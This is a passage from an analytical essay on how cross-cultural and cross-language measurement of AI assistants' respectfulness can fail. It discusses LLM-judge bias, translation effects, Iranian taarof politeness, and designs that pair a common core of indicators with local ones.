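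Preferences between answers can also change with language. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, gave four judges the same pairs of answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two. Between 10.7 and 14.4 percent of preferences differed from those made in English. All four judges were most accurate in English, although they did not systematically favour English answers. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in African ones.

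*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of Korean customer support, uses several forms of each criterion, some of them with the same meaning. If a judge gives the same dialogue different verdicts under two forms with the same meaning, at least one verdict must be wrong, so a developer can check the judge without knowing the right answers.

The central *CuBEs* result needs a similar check, because the researchers added the country to both the conversations and the judge's instructions. Two of the four possible combinations are missing:

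| | Judge not told the country | Judge told the country |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations without a setting | 8.78 | Not reported |
| Conversations set in 12 countries | Not reported | 2.72 |

Rescoring the existing conversations with a judge that knew nothing of the country would show what caused the drop. If the new judge also gave the 12-country conversations about 2.7, the cause would be the conversations; if it gave them nearly 9, the cause would be the original judge.

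Translating a test also rewords it, and any rewording moves the score a little. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured this effect by having ten models choose between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences, with 0.5 meaning no preference. The models averaged 0.536 in English and 0.506 in Hindi. Rewording the English typically moved the average by only 0.008, so rewording alone does not explain the drop in Hindi. The drop remained when Kumar kept only the faithful translations.

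The lower score still did not show that the models were fairer in Hindi. An item's English score correlated at .48 with its score after rewording, but at only .23 with its score after translation into another language. Within Hindi, scores for an item and its rewording correlated at .84. The Hindi test therefore measured something stable, but not the same pattern of preferences as the English test. Kumar could not tell whether the models held different stereotypes in Hindi or the translations expressed different stereotypes.

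### What each use of an indicator requires

An indicator can still be useful for some purposes when the check behind it is faulty. Suppose the developer's check catches 90 percent of insults in English but only 50 percent in Japanese. In both languages, model X insults users in 2 percent of its replies and model Y in 4 percent. An update then halves X's rate.

| Replies the check flags | English | Japanese |
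|---|---|---|
| Model X | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| Model X after the update | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Model Y | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The check correctly shows in both languages that the update halved the insults and that X is better than Y, but it wrongly suggests that X is ruder in English than in Japanese. If the developer allows at most 1.5 percent of replies to be flagged, the version of X before the update fails in English and passes in Japanese, though it behaves identically in both languages.

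| Use | What has to be true | What can differ without doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking one model in one language | The indicator reflects the value in that language, and the prompts and judge stay the same | The judge's accuracy in other languages |
| Ranking models within a country | The indicator reflects the value there, and the judge treats every model alike | What the value means elsewhere |
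| Comparing countries | The indicator reflects the same value everywhere, the prompts are equally hard, and the judge is equally strict | How good people think a model should be |
| Applying one worldwide pass mark | All of the above, and the mark is a reasonable minimum everywhere | Very little |

The third use requires something close to scalar invariance, but for a judge's scores instead of people's answers. Few researchers have looked into this. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* notes that specialists in measurement have given little attention to whether tests of language models measure consistently across languages.

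Setting a pass mark also means deciding how much is enough. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of 596 short conversations, in which GPT-5 Thinking scores each reply from 1 to 7 for how well it follows the company's rules. OpenAI counts a 6 or 7 as a pass. GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent.

Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the conversations are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur. They recommend comparing models with each other, and they report results by model and by section of the rules, not by language or country. Even the ranking needs some care, because GPT-5 Thinking was both the grader and the top scorer, and *CuBEs* found that models in the GPT-5 family tended to favour their own output.

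### Four ways to score "respectful"

The developer in the invented consultation could turn "respectful" into a score in at least four ways.

The cheapest indicator is one LLM judge's rating, in every language, of whether a reply is respectful. This gives a single score for every group, but it also applies the judge's interpretation of "respectful" to all of them. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) shows what that can miss. It tested models on *taarof*, an Iranian form of ritual politeness in which people decline offers at first and insist on paying. When a taxi driver says "Be my guest this time", a passenger who simply thanks the driver and leaves has taken the offer too literally.

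A general politeness classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but in situations that called for *taarof*, only 41.7 percent of its replies did what Iranians would expect. Current models probably do better, since the ones tested are old and just prompting GPT-4o in Persian raised its success rate by 33 percentage points. Even with a better model, the classifier would still rate the passenger who says thank you and leaves as polite.

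A second option is to keep the developer's existing check but rename it from "respectful" to "does not insult the user". Judges agree much more about something they can point to in the text, as they did about refusals. The check still would not work equally well in every language, because it would miss the rudeness of overly familiar Japanese. It may also be too easy to pass. If current assistants almost never insult anyone, every model will pass and the developer won't learn which one treats people best.

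The narrower wording also drops much of what people endorsed, and it may drop more for some groups than for others. The developer can measure this by asking participants for examples of respectful behaviour and counting how many the check covers. Suppose that, out of 100 examples from each group, it covers 40 from English speakers, 25 from Spanish speakers and 15 from Japanese speakers. A pass would then be the weakest evidence of what Japanese speakers consider respectful behaviour, although they supported the original statement as strongly as the other groups.

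The third design keeps a common core and adds local indicators. Every language would have the check for insults, and perhaps one for whether the assistant mocks the user's decisions. The Japanese version would also score formality, and the Spanish version would score the greeting. Reviewers in every language would rate the same 20 replies, much as participants rate anchoring vignettes, so that the local scores can be related to each other. If the Japanese reviewers give those replies an average of 3.0 and the Spanish reviewers give them 3.5, the developer can add 0.5 to the Japanese scores before comparing them with the Spanish ones.

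As with vignettes, this correction works only if the 20 replies are equally respectful in both languages. If the translator made them too casual in Japanese, the correction would hide a real fault. The core of elements that every group recognises also shrinks as more groups join. If each group has an independent 80 percent chance of recognising any given element of respect, about half the elements remain with three groups but only 7 percent with 12.

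Local indicators take a lot of work. For the ritual of *taarof* alone, Gohari Sadr and colleagues identified 30 types from 15 sources and built 450 scenarios, which five native speakers reviewed. They also had to include cases where *taarof* is inappropriate. An Iranian chief executive who declines an employee's traditional tea may seem disrespectful, so "decline the first offer" would be a bad rule by itself.

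OpenAI already separates global rules from local ones in a similar way. According to its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), some prohibitions apply in every country, including those on helping with persecution or mass surveillance. A localised version of ChatGPT may change its language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. Honorifics and greetings are matters of tone, so most of what the Japanese and Spanish participants wanted could vary locally. It is less clear whether the policy would let a local version meet a wish that the assistant not question a parent's decision.

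The fourth design gives each language its own indicator with no common core, much like assembling a new questionnaire for each culture. It suits a team building a product for one country, but the developer could not compare a result of 90 percent in Japan with one of 70 percent in Spain.

| Design | Tracking and ranking within a country | Comparing countries or setting one pass mark | Main cost |
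|---|---|---|---|
| One judge's score for "respectful" | Only where local people have checked it | Not without evidence of equal meaning and strictness | The judge decides what respect means |
| "Does not insult the user" | Yes, for insults | Yes, if the check is equally accurate everywhere | Drops formality, greetings and regard for decisions |
| Common core with local indicators | Yes | Yes for the core on the same condition; for the rest, only as far as the shared examples hold | Expert work in every language, and a core that shrinks |
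| Separate local indicators | Yes | No | No common minimum and no comparison |

The common core with local indicators seems worth the effort for a developer with reviewers in only three languages, but the check for insults is the better choice for a developer with 70 languages and a small budget.

### Local prejudice

Critics can object that local indicators would reward a model for repeating local prejudice. If most people in a country think a respectful assistant speaks more deferentially to men than to women, an indicator that reflects their view will give a higher score to a model that does so. A local indicator may also treat the majority's manners as everyone's. Native Persian speakers gave the expected response in 81.8 percent of the situations that called for *taarof*, and people who grew up with Persian as a heritage language did so in 60 percent. A model with a perfect score would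 therefore follow the custom more strictly than many of the people it is supposed to suit.

This is a serious problem for a developer who trains a model to maximise the local score, but less so for one who only wants to know how a model comes across. The developer can also limit local variation, for instance by including in the core a rule that the assistant treats men and women alike. Reporting results separately for minorities and age groups would show whose manners the indicator reflects, though five annotators per country, as in *CuBEs*, are far too few for that.

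A worldwide indicator based on the average of all participants can fail to reflect minority views in every country, so making an indicator worldwide does not solve the problem by itself. Letting users choose how formally the assistant addresses them would help more than either kind of indicator, at least where the choice affects nobody else.

### Imposed meanings

The opposite objection is that a global standard imposes one culture's meaning on everyone. The *taarof* results give this some support. Non-Iranian participants gave the expected response in 42.3 percent of the situations that called for *taarof*, about as often as the best model did with English prompts. A team without Iranian members could easily have judged the model's replies polite and seen nothing wrong with the classifier.

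How strong the objection is depends on where the standard came from. It is fair if an American team writes a definition of respect and translates it. It is much weaker if several groups list what they mean by respect and keep only what the lists share, because each group recognises what is left. That shared core can still be unfair because of what it omits, particularly if the developer gives no weight to the meanings that are specific to each group.

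Some standards are meant to override local opinion. A rule against helping a government persecute a minority would be worth keeping even in a country where most people approved of the persecution. A developer who defends such a rule needs a moral argument and should not claim that people everywhere endorsed the rule.

### Whose meaning should govern

Suppose a perfect study found that older Japanese users think respect requires formal speech, while younger ones find formal speech cold. The developer would still have to choose how the assistant speaks. The developer could go by the majority's preference, the user's age, the user's stated preference or the wishes of whoever would be more offended. Further research could measure how many people each rule would disappoint, and how badly, but it could not settle whether it is worse to offend a few people deeply or many people slightly.

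The choice is harder when other people are involved. A teenager might ask an assistant for help refusing a marriage that their parents have arranged. The parents think a respectful assistant would support their authority, and the teenager thinks it would support the teenager's decision. Both uses of "respectful" may be clear, and a survey could establish how common each is. But even if 80 percent of the country sided with the parents, that would not by itself give the assistant a reason to take their side.

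OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) similarly argues that what it means to be "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgements, and that a more intelligent model would still need someone to decide the trade-offs. Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the rules, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company also collects public views, but its staff decide which to adopt.
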